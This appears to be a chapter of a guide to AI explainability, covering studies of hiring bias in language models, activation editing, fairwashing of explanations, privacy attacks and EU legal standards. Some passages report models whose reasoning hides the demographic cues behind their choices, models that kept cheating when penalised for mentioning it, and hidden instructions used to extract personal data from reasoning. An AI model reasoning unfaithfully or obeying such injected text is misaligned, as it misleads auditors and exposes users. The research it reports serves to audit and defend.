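The instructions appeared to work with a simple prompt, and the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. Mistral's gap, for example, rose from 2 to 11 points. All the gaps that emerged favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

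The gaps were hard to predict. With text from Meta's careers page, the three hosted models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but came back when the employer also wanted only the top 10 percent. Removing the diversity phrases from Meta's text made little difference, so they probably didn't cause the gaps.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no case where a model cited race or gender. They also looked at 63 résumés for which changing the demographic cue changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's reasoning never acknowledged the cue. An employer that audited these explanations would have found no sign of the gap of 10 to 11 points.

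Removing names might not solve the problem. When the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

#### Changing the activations

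Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by editing the open-weight models' activations while they ran:

1. Run texts that signal each group through the model, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, u, associated with race or gender. The researchers also rescaled it so that a few very large numbers would not dominate.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.
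4. For every new activation v, replace its position along u with the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

For example, if the White average along the direction were 4 and the Black average were 2, the edit would set every activation's value along that direction to 3 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

The edit usually cut the gap to below 1 point and always to below 2.5, in the same settings where instructions alone left gaps of up to 11. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers calculated the directions from a separate set of artificial examples. This is fairly good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest loss in Gemma-3 12B.

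An employer that runs an open-weight model would need to repeat the tests on its own vacancies before relying on this method. The study used résumés from one field, its prompts generally had no detailed job description, and it covered only Black and White candidates, and only men and women.

An internal difference between groups also doesn't show that the model's decisions differ. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in models' activations linked to a person's perceived expertise. Adding it to Gemma-2 2B's activations raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8 percent. In a separate task, mentioning the user's race or gender in work-related questions shifted the models' activations along this direction but hardly changed how complex the answers were. Such a shift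 is still a good reason to test more outputs, because the bias might appear in a different setting.

### What later studies found

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found similar biases with the same résumés, but the gaps were only about 3 to 5 points. They suggest the gaps were smaller because their models reasoned before answering. They had a language model propose possible biases, create paired versions of each application and check whether the reasoning cited the factor that differed between them. Five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured Black candidates, usually without citing gender or race as a reason.

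The method can also find biases that nobody listed in advance. In loan decisions, some models favoured applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method detected 85 percent of the cases, so finding no bias is useful but not conclusive evidence that a model is unbiased. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors much more often than the other models. Its reasoning sometimes included statements that these factors were irrelevant, but a reader could not tell from those statements whether the factors had affected the decision.

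Newer models may be less biased, at least on simple tests. Of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates. The later models either had no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. But the prompts did not include company culture text or a demand for only the best candidates, so the results do not show whether the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found would return.

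Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The estimates for the male versions were 1 to 2.8 percent higher on average. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in wording, such as "technical lead" and "people manager". When the researchers separated the two effects on 300 résumés, the wording mattered in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the name, title and pronouns mattered in only four. A model that favours women for interviews may still suggest lower salaries for them, so an employer has to test each output it uses.

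The largest of these studies points to training as a cause of bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 percent more often than White ones, but chose disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. In ten pairs of models compared before and after this training, the advantages for women and Black candidates became about five times as large, and the disability penalty more than doubled.

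Wang and colleagues then examined Olmo 3, whose training data is public. In the safety part of that data, texts that argued for equality mentioned disability 40 percent less often than race. After training, the model's internal representation of disability also shifted less favourably than those of race and gender. The data is therefore a plausible cause, but the researchers did not retrain the model on more balanced data to see whether the penalty disappeared.

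### Explanations that make a biased model look fair

A provider can hide bias by choosing which true explanation to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender that tells a woman she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she were a man. The lender claims to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, but it leaves out this one, which needs only one change.

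Using a model trained on the Adult data, they tested whether an auditor would notice if the provider avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. Even with the full code and random seeds, an auditor who checked the first 10 cases found nothing wrong, while one who checked 100 found 8 that broke the stated rule. At that rate, a random sample of 10 cases would miss the problem 43 percent of the time, and an auditor would need to check about 36 cases for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If the provider chooses its rule after seeing the explanations, checking more cases may not help at all.

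Attributions are also easy to manipulate. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), Hwang, Bell and colleagues explained the same model's result for one person twice. When they grouped ages into 12 ranges for the second explanation, age fell from the most important input to the fifth most important. Merging racial categories could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. Analysts often group data like this for good reasons, so the change would not look suspicious. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) gets a similar effect by choosing the background cases that SHAP uses for comparison.

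Researchers call such practices fairwashing. A provider can also present a simple, fair-looking model that agrees with the real one in most cases, or build a model to fool SHAP and LIME, as Slack and colleagues did. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), fairwashing can succeed even when auditors see the real model's predictions, if they rely on explanations to judge that model's fairness.

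The best check is to test the model's decisions, as it is for models built to fool SHAP and LIME. In the loan example, a single query that changed only the applicant's sex would have exposed the problem. To find proxies, the auditor should compare groups on cases that the provider did not select. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) warns that a carefully chosen sample can make a biased system look fair. If the auditor uses explanations, the provider should fix in advance the method, the comparison group, the grouping of inputs, the seeds and the rule for choosing among counterfactuals.

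### Deciding what to change

A confirmed disparity can lead to several decisions, and only some of them require an explanation:

| Decision | Evidence that supports it | Is an explanation needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Change an input | The input's effect shrinks sharply once the analyst accounts for the protected trait | Yes, to find the input |
| Retrain the model | The disparity comes from biased outcomes or gaps in the training data | Yes, to find what to correct |
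| Move the threshold | Another cut-off narrows the gap at an acceptable cost | No |
| Withdraw the system | A serious gap remains after other remedies, or returns when the prompt changes | No |

Developers can reduce bias by adjusting an input instead of deleting it. For example, a long credit history reveals that someone is older, so Sharma suggests that a lender could cap its length and keep some of its predictive value. But a combination of inputs may still reveal age, so the lender has to measure the disparity again.

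In the part-time example, the lender should train the model to predict repayment rather than the officers' decisions, although it has repayment records only for the people it approved. Deleting the part-time input would not fix the underlying problem, because the model could learn the officers' bias from a replacement such as occupation. Moving the threshold would not help either, because any threshold above 25 percent approves everyone. Separate thresholds for women and men would use sex directly and could be disparate treatment.

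An employer using a hosted model can remove names, rewrite the prompt or try another model, and then repeat the paired tests with its real prompt and vacancies. If a large gap remains, the employer has enough evidence to stop using the model, even if nobody knows what causes it.

Statistical testing is also enough for comparing suppliers, checking a model after an update, or choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models. Gao and colleagues could measure each model's bias even though they allowed the models to answer only "yes" or "no". Employers and their suppliers have a growing legal reason to run such tests. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

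## Using explanations to manage privacy risk

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers understanding an AI system necessary for using it lawfully. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) defines interpretability as how well people can grasp a model's workings, and explainability as the ability to give clear reasons for a particular output. The EDPS distinguishes both from transparency, the duty to inform the people whose data the system uses. Understanding the system helps an institution meet that duty, but the institution must still inform those people.

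The EDPS guidance covers EU institutions and does not set compliance rules, so a company can borrow its approach but cannot prove compliance by following it. For opaque systems, the EDPS suggests documentation, techniques such as LIME or SHAP, and statistical analysis of the outputs. It is more confident in these techniques than the evidence justifies. It gives the example of an image explanation that helps radiologists follow a model's reading of a chest X-ray, but in the trial with hospital clinicians, such explanations did not clearly protect them from a biased model. The chapter on explainability also does not discuss what an explanation might disclose, although explanations can cause privacy leaks as well as help to trace them.

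### Finding where leaked personal data came from

Suppose an insurer's chatbot gives a customer a stranger's phone number. The number may have been in the text the model received, such as the prompt or a retrieved document, or the model may have memorised it in training or guessed it. The insurer can correct a document's access settings, but only the provider can deal with memorised text, and deleting data will not prevent a guess.

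The saved prompt and retrieved passages are the easiest place to start. If the number appears in them, the investigator replaces it with an invented one and reruns the request many times. If the chatbot now gives the invented number, the text was the source. If it still gives the real number, the model has another source.

Exact copying of long training passages seems to be rare in ordinary use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the outputs of three fully open models against their complete training data. With ordinary sentences as prompts, at most 0.03 percent of outputs were complete copies of at least 50 tokens, compared with 0.14 to 0.52 percent when the prompts were the openings of training documents. With no prompt, or only one common word, the models often reproduced as much training text as with those openings,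 but most of it was licences, code and templates. The models had no chat training, and a phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, so these rates do not measure how often a chatbot leaks personal data.

Exact matching misses reworded facts, so *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) defines memorised personal data as a link between a person and a fact that someone can recover from the model. On this view, an organisation that receives an erasure request must find out which links the model has learned before it can remove them. The model may also infer a person's characteristics from their writing, or make those characteristics up.

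Guesses can look like memorised data. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure how much of the answer the prompt already contains:

cue = length of the longest run of characters shared with the prompt / length of the personal data

If the prompt contains the fax number 555 0142 8817 and the model produces the phone number 555 0142 8819, the cue is 10/11, or 0.91, because the model had to supply only one of the 11 digits.

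Researchers gave three models the text that preceded email addresses and phone numbers in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, correctly completed 1.08 percent of the email addresses and 0.23 percent of the phone numbers. The average cue score was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the rest. When the researchers counted only cases with low cue scores, the success rate fell almost to zero in all 32 languages tested.

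Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated how much personal data models memorise. However, they tested older and fairly small models. Strong cues in a prompt also don't prove that the model guessed an email address, because it may have memorised one that is easy to guess. A useful control is to ask about invented people. If the model gives them addresses of the same form, such as first name, last name and employer, it is probably following a pattern.

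| Source | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or retrieved document | The answer changes when invented data replaces the real data | Remove the data or restrict access to it |
| Memorised training text | The data recurs in new sessions with few cues; the provider finds it in the training data | The provider removes it or blocks it |
| Guess | The prompt supplies most of it; invented people get similar answers | Filter the output |

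A correct guess still gives the user somebody's real address, so the insurer needs the filter even if the model memorised nothing.

Personal data can also influence an answer without appearing in it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) examines whether an observer can tell from a routine answer that the model's context included a particular memory about the user, such as a pregnancy. A text search of the answer would miss this kind of leak, but comparing answers generated with and without the memory could reveal it.

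Customers of hosted models can test the context but usually cannot search the training data. For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 professionals in fields such as law and healthcare, and identified being unable to trace outputs to data as a central obstacle to assessing risk. Some interviewees protected themselves by deleting names or deliberately distorting what they typed.

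### Rakuten's personal-data probes

Filtering out personal data before a model processes it prevents some leaks. The Japanese technology company Rakuten does this for messages to its AI agents, using probes built with the interpretability company Goodfire. A deployer can use this design even with a hosted model, because the probes read the activations of a separate, smaller model that processes the same text. The probes detect personal data in the text but do not show what the main model does with it.

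Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the system. Each message goes through Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and a sparse autoencoder converts one layer's activations into features. A classifier then labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. To avoid training on customers' real data, the team trained the classifier only on artificial messages, then tested it on real ones in English and Japanese.

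The probes on features found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations did. Barclays and most earlier researchers found the opposite. Goodfire suggests that the unusually large gap between artificial and real messages may explain the difference, and reports that the advantage did not hold on English-only data.

The comparison with other kinds of detector was less one-sided:

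| Alternative | How the feature probe compared |
|---|---|
| Asking the same Llama model to find personal data | Much better: an F1 score of 96 percent, against 51 percent |
| Asking GPT-5 Mini or Claude Opus 4.1 | Similar accuracy at about a tenth and a five-hundredth of the cost |
| A small language model fine-tuned for the task | Equal at finding the exact text, worse at finding at least half of it |

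The fine-tuned detector was also considerably smaller than Llama, so a company that only needs to find these four kinds of data has little reason to choose the probes. The probes make more sense if the company expects to add other checks, since each new probe adds almost no expense once Llama is running. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but it sells technology like the probes, so a buyer should repeat the comparison on its own messages.

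### How explanations leak personal data

An explanation can reveal that a person's record was in the training data. If everyone in that data had the same disease, for instance, this would also reveal that the person had it. A model's predictions often have higher confidence for cases it was trained on, so small changes to the inputs hardly affect its output. Gradient-based attributions for those cases are then small and similar across inputs, and an attacker who sees this pattern can infer that the record was probably in the training data.

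Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that this attack worked on shopping records and Texas hospital stays. The models trained on these records were much more accurate on their training data than on new data (98 percent against 52 percent for the hospital stays). On census and diabetes records, where the two accuracies were close, the attack did no better than guessing. It also failed with LIME in smaller tests. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to LIME's use of unrealistic inputs, which can also make its explanations less faithful.

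The attack also failed on images, but a later one succeeded. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of such attacks, reports that the later attack reached an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 on a set of small photographs. A version without explanations also beat older attacks, so part of that success came from a better way of querying the model. Many studies change several things at once, so their results overstate how much the explanation itself reveals.

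Counterfactuals can also reveal whether a person's data was used to train a model, through the size of the smallest change to that data that would reverse the decision. The most successful attack that Oksuz and colleagues cite for a credit dataset identified 5.13 percent of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. If half the people the attacker checked were in the training data, about 84 percent of those flagged would be correctly identified, but if only one in 100 were, about 5 percent would be. Several other combinations of data and method gave results close to chance.

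#### Working back to the person's own data

A stolen or shared explanation can expose the person it describes, even if the model never trained on their data. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose each extra 1,000 euros of income lowers the predicted risk by 0.004, the average income is 40,000 euros, and the report gives income a share of −0.06. The applicant's income is then

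40,000 + (−0.06 / −0.004) × 1,000 = 55,000 euros

With more complex models, an attacker can approximate the relationship by requesting explanations for invented applicants. Oksuz and colleagues describe a successful test of this approach on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. In another study, attackers inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model did not use those traits, because other inputs were correlated with them.

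#### Showing other people's records

Some explanations show the training cases that most influenced an output, which gives other people's data to whoever asks for the explanation. If a person's own record appears among the cases shown for their prediction, this also confirms that the record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues found that, when the five most influential cases were shown, this happened for 63 percent of the diabetes patients and 21 percent of the people in the census data.

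Unusual people were often more exposed. The rate was 100 percent for patients under ten, who made up 0.2 percent of the diabetes data, and 40 percent for Asian and Pacific Islander people in the census data. But it was 16 percent for Black people in the census data, so belonging to a minority did not always increase the risk. These were simple models trained on 2,000 records, so each diabetes training set included only about four children under ten. Even so, a lender should not explain a refusal by showing an applicant three real borrowers who defaulted.

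#### Copying the model

A counterfactual lies close to the point where the decision changes, so it reveals more about the model than a plain refusal. If a lender's only rule is a minimum income between 0 and 100,000 euros, someone who sees only approvals and refusals needs about ten applications to find the cut-off to the nearest 100 euros, while a precise counterfactual reveals it at once. An attacker who uses counterfactuals to copy the model threatens the provider's trade secrets and can search the copy for personal data without the provider noticing.

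Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) produced a copy that agreed with the original model in about 93 percent of cases after 1,000 queries. Later attacks needed fewer queries. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), copies of a credit model agreed with it in 80 to 95 percent of test cases after 100 queries, depending on how the service generated its counterfactuals. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) reports perfect copies of models built from decision trees.

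### Personal data in written reasoning

These attacks mostly involve tabular data and images. Oksuz and colleagues found little mature research on explanations from language models, so the percentages above can't be assumed to apply to chatbots. A simpler and better-studied problem is that language models repeat personal data from the prompt in their written reasoning.

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models more room to reason made their final answers more cautious but put more personal data into the reasoning. An attacker can sometimes extract that data by hiding instructions in a document the model reads. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) confirmed that asking for written reasoning increases leakage, especially of high-risk data. It compared several filters, and none worked best in every case. A Claude Opus model acting as a judge caught the most leaks,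 while GLiNER2, a small model that finds names and similar items, gave the best protection when the researchers weighted leaks by severity. Both did badly on some models' reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1's.

Developers can also teach models to leave personal data out of their reasoning. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructions in the prompt work best for the strongest models, while weaker ones need further training. Both methods greatly reduced exposure of personal data and hardly affected the models' usefulness. But an investigator may need to know whether a claimant's illness influenced a decision. Reasoning that never mentions illnesses cannot show this, and the illness may still influence the decision, just as the cheating continued when OpenAI penalised models for mentioning it. Where possible, it is safer to let the model reason freely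 and restrict who can read its reasoning.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is a less detailed explanation. A letter that gives the main reasons in words, without decimals, makes it much harder to infer someone's income. But it also omits smaller influences and gives the applicant less to check or contest.

Results from adding noise to the attributions have varied widely. *DeepLeak* (2026) tested noise, along with hiding or capping some values, on image models. Oksuz and colleagues report that these measures cut membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 percent and made the explanations at most 3.3 percent less useful on average. In another study, altering the explanations lowered the accuracy of copied models by less than one percentage point. An attacker can also request the same explanation repeatedly and average the responses to reduce the noise. If the noise is independent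 each time, averaging 100 responses reduces it to a tenth, so the service should store the first explanation and return it for every repeat request.

Differential privacy adds noise earlier, during training, so that no single record can affect the model much. This mathematically limits what the model, and any explanation calculated only from it, can reveal about a training record. But it can seriously reduce the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations, and it does not protect the person whose case the service is explaining.

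| Defence | Main benefit | Cost to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer details | Hides exact values | Incomplete, and harder to contest |
| Noise | Can hide who was in the training data | Less faithful; identical applicants may get different reasons |
| Differential privacy | Limits leakage about training records | May explain a less accurate model, and explain it less well |
| Query limits | Slow down copying | None for a single explanation, but fewer tests are possible |
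| Full details for a regulator only | Keeps sensitive details from other recipients | None for the regulator; the affected person gets less |

Query limits also hinder honest investigators, since methods such as SHAP need many queries. A provider can give identified auditors a higher limit. Even strict limits may not stop an attacker who needs only 100 queries or uses several accounts.

Giving the full explanation only to a regulator preserves its faithfulness, but it cannot replace the explanation owed to the person. In the EU, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling lets an authority or court decide how much of the disputed material the person may see. An organisation should therefore choose its defence based on who receives the explanation. It should also test the version it sends, because noise or omissions can make a faithful attribution misleading.

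### Keeping enough to reconstruct a decision

The records that make an output explainable are also a privacy risk. A saved prompt may contain a full medical history, and retrieved documents may name people unrelated to the case. The EDPS lists indiscriminate storage, breaches of stored data and incomplete erasure among the risks of AI systems. But an organisation that deletes these records after a week cannot use them to investigate a complaint that arrives six months later.

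It helps to decide separately for each kind of record:

| Record | Personal data it can hold | What deletion costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and retrieved passages | Details of the person and of others | The decision can no longer be rerun |
| Written reasoning | Repeated details and guesses about the person | Leads to test, and exact restarts of an agent |
| Attributions and counterfactuals | Values that someone may work back to | Proof of how the organisation chose its reasons |
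| Comparison cases used by SHAP | Records of past applicants | The same shares can no longer be recalculated |
| Activations | Traces of everything in the prompt | Little, if the prompt and weights survive |

The last two rows are easy to overlook. A background set of 100 past applicants contains data about 100 real people, so artificial or averaged cases are safer if they give similar explanations. Rerunning the model can recreate activations, so there is seldom a reason to keep them.

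Removing names from saved prompts protects people but can destroy evidence. If a rejected applicant alleges racial bias, the investigator needs the original name to test whether it affected the decision. The organisation can instead replace names with codes and keep the key in a separate store that few employees can open. It can delete the key when it no longer needs to rerun the decision. The remaining text may still identify someone with an unusual history.

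How long to keep the full record depends on the decision. For a loan or job application, it is sensible to keep it until the deadline for complaints or legal claims has passed, and longer if a dispute is still open. The record of a chatbot's answer about delivery times may be needed for only a few days. Once the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs applies, it will not justify keeping a prompt for that long if the log can serve its purpose without it.

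Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data, with encryption, narrow access rights, time limits and a record of who opened them. These are standard security measures, but none of the studies they reviewed tested how well such measures stop attacks that use explanations. With a hosted model, the provider may also hold prompts and hidden reasoning that the deployer cannot see or delete. The contract should set a deletion date for the provider's copies and let the deployer postpone it while a case is under investigation.

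## Deciding whether the explanation meets the requirement

An explanation can be faithful, clear and safe to disclose and still fall short of what the law requires. Take the invented applicant with a low income and a missed payment, whom the lender refused because the model predicted a default risk of 0.40 and the limit was 0.25. Suppose the SHAP values are accurate, and the lender writes that the main reasons were a missed payment and insufficient income. Whether this letter is good enough depends on the duty it answers:

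| Duty | Does the letter meet it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Probably | Nothing, if these were the principal reasons |
| GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | Probably not | Which data the lender used, and how it arrived at this score |
| AI Act, Article 86, where it applies | Only in part | The model's role, here that the score alone decided the case |
| Model validation | No | Evidence that the model and the explanation method work |

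The lender could add that the risk would have been 0.22 with an adequate income, and that it would then have approved the loan. This would bring the letter much closer to the GDPR standard, since the CJEU suggested that such information might be enough. The lender would still be wise to list the data it used.

An organisation can judge a finished explanation by listing what the duty requires the recipient to learn or be able to do, and checking whether the explanation covers each item accurately. It should then test the explanation by giving it to people like the recipient and setting them a task that matches the duty, such as finding a planted error in the data. The FCA's trial showed that asking people whether they found an explanation helpful is not a substitute for this test.

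In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods with several areas of European and German law, including data protection, fiduciary duties and product liability. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them. The main gaps were in correctness and in estimates of how certain an explanation is. For example, a share of 0.18 for the missed payment looks exact even if the software estimated it from a sample. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the GDPR, legal experts found the examples hard to understand and short of information.

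### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, turned parts of the AI Act into a scoring system:

1. A legal expert on the team worked out who must receive each explanation, what it must cover and when.
2. The team translated these duties into properties. For Article 86, an explanation must include only inputs that influenced the output, leave out none that did, stay stable when the input barely changes, and be short. It must also resist manipulation to some extent.
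3. They chose ten methods that at least 10 of 30 recent surveys had covered, and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the team then changed all of them.
4. They excluded methods that did not suit a provision, such as purely global methods for Article 86, and averaged the ratings for the rest. Mandatory properties counted most.

For Article 86, SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, which average 0.80. The three best methods for each set of duties were:

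| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explaining a decision to the person affected | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14: helping deployers interpret and oversee the system | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

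Anchors searches for a short if-then rule that almost always produces the same decision in similar cases. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to help build a set of rules. A partial dependence plot shows how the average score changes as one input varies.

Anchors ranks second for Article 86 even though it got the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues consider mandatory. Its very short rules raise its average score enough to make up for this. If methods had to score at least 3 out of 5 on every mandatory property, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would qualify.

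The ranking did not change when the team varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but the team did not report a similar test of the ratings, which involve more judgement. SHAP's 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation seems high, given that Slack and colleagues built models that produced misleading SHAP explanations. Its top score for faithfulness applies only to exact SHAP values, and most deployers of hosted models have to use approximations.

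Even SHAP got only 3 out of 5 for completeness, brevity and level of detail. None of the ten methods can describe the AI system's role in the wider decision, which Article 86 also requires, so the deployer must add it. Sovrano and colleagues state that their scores do not prove compliance, and they have not yet tested them on real systems. Their list of required properties is probably more useful than the ranking, because a deployer's lawyers and engineers can use it to agree on minimum standards before choosing a method.

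### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

The CJEU based its standard on the right to contest an automated decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common explanations do little to support that right because they seldom show whether the decision was wrong. Much of the research on counterfactuals concerns recourse, or helping people change their circumstances to get a better result next time, whereas someone who contests a decision believes the original result should have been in their favour.

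A decision can be correct in two senses. A normatively correct decision matches the truth, as when a lender refuses someone who would have defaulted, though usually nobody can know this at the time. An epistemically correct decision is the one the lender would make if it knew the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's data and applied its own threshold. The actual decision can differ from both because it relies on an estimated probability and on recorded data that may contain mistakes. Showing that it differs from either one is a strong reason to overturn it.

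Their first theorem concerns counterfactuals. Suppose two applicants are so similar that they should get the same decision, but a counterfactual shows that the model would approve one and refuse the other. The model must be wrong about one of them, but the counterfactual does not show which.

In a simplified version of their counterexample, a lender wants to approve everyone with more than a 50 percent chance of repaying, but its faulty model approves people whose true chance is between 25 and 75 percent and refuses everyone else. An applicant with a 20 percent chance is refused and learns that the model would approve a similar person with a 26 percent chance. The refusal is correct, and the model's mistake is that it would approve the other person.

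They found a similar case in German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This absurd result shows that the model is unreliable for people like this applicant, but not that the applicant deserved the loan. The tree was a deliberately extreme example. It was right 68 percent of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70 percent of the time.

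Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for Anchors and LIME. A conflict between a LIME explanation and common sense is the weakest evidence of the three, because it may show only that some nearby probability is wrong, not that any decision is.

They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision:

- **Wrong data.** The lender recorded a debt that belongs to someone else, and the model approves the application once the lender corrects the record.
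- **Evidence the model never considered.** A student accused of cheating produces drafts and a version history that show how the essay developed.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The lender repeats its training process with different arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and the resulting models disagree about the applicant.

The third kind is weaker than the other two. Suppose 30 of 100 equally good models approve an applicant and 70 refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so the process has at least a 30 percent chance of producing a wrong decision for this person. The result depended partly on luck, but the refusal may still be correct, so this seems a better reason for a review than for an automatic reversal.

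Applicants would need to see their data, try a limited number of changed inputs and submit further evidence. They would also need to know how much the outputs of equally good models differ for their case. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people these rights already, although they acknowledge that providing all this could be costly and expose trade secrets. They go further than the CJEU by arguing that standard explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply.

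The FCA's trial supports the emphasis on data, because explaining how the algorithm worked hardly helped people spot the false entry.

### When a counterfactual supports a challenge

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. An explanation meets it by showing a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it could not justify overturning the decision. By that standard, the applicant who needed to ask for 38 more would probably have grounds for a review.

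Counterfactuals work best in discrimination cases. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is a strong reason to demand a review because race should not have mattered. Other cases require more evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, challenged employers that had used personality tests to screen applicants for low-skill jobs. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his disorder affected the result and was not relevant to the work.

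The provider may also leave out the counterfactual that matters. A model might still reject a candidate if the provider changes only the race or only the sex on the application, but accept the candidate if the provider changes both. With three protected traits that each have two values, there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. She would discover the mistake only if her counterfactual happened to include that ratio, but she could find it immediately if the bank showed her its records. In another example, a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, apparently because vegan diets often lack iron. He has thalassemia, which tends to leave him with too much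 iron, but he needs medical knowledge to see why this makes the prediction doubtful.

One proposal is to let people choose their own counterfactuals and query the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. The limit guards against privacy leaks and copying of the model. Even a few queries chosen by a loan applicant would make cherry-picking harder, since the lender could no longer decide alone which counterfactuals the applicant sees.

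### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that technical explanations can create a "regulatory fiction" in which a company formally complies but the customer learns nothing useful. Górski draws a comparison with court judgments, where the judge must set out the facts, the relevant law and the reasoning that connects them, but isn't expected to describe which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert's report must do more than state that the expert has decided, and Górski expects the same of a bank that buys a credit score.

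A lender following this approach might write, "You have 150 euros a month left from your recorded income after paying your existing debts. The loan payments would be 220 euros a month, and our policy requires that you can afford them from your income." The applicant can understand this and dispute every figure in it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) similarly examines whether explanations serve the purposes for which the law requires people to give reasons.

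A lender can write a convincing justification whatever the model did. If the model refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, the letter about affordability would misstate the reason for the decision, even if every figure in it were correct, and would not meet the Dun & Bradstreet standard. Górski suggests that a language model could draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, which would make misleading ones easier to produce. A justification therefore needs a check that the reasons it gives affected the result, for instance by changing the income and rerunning the model.

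### The case for the existing methods

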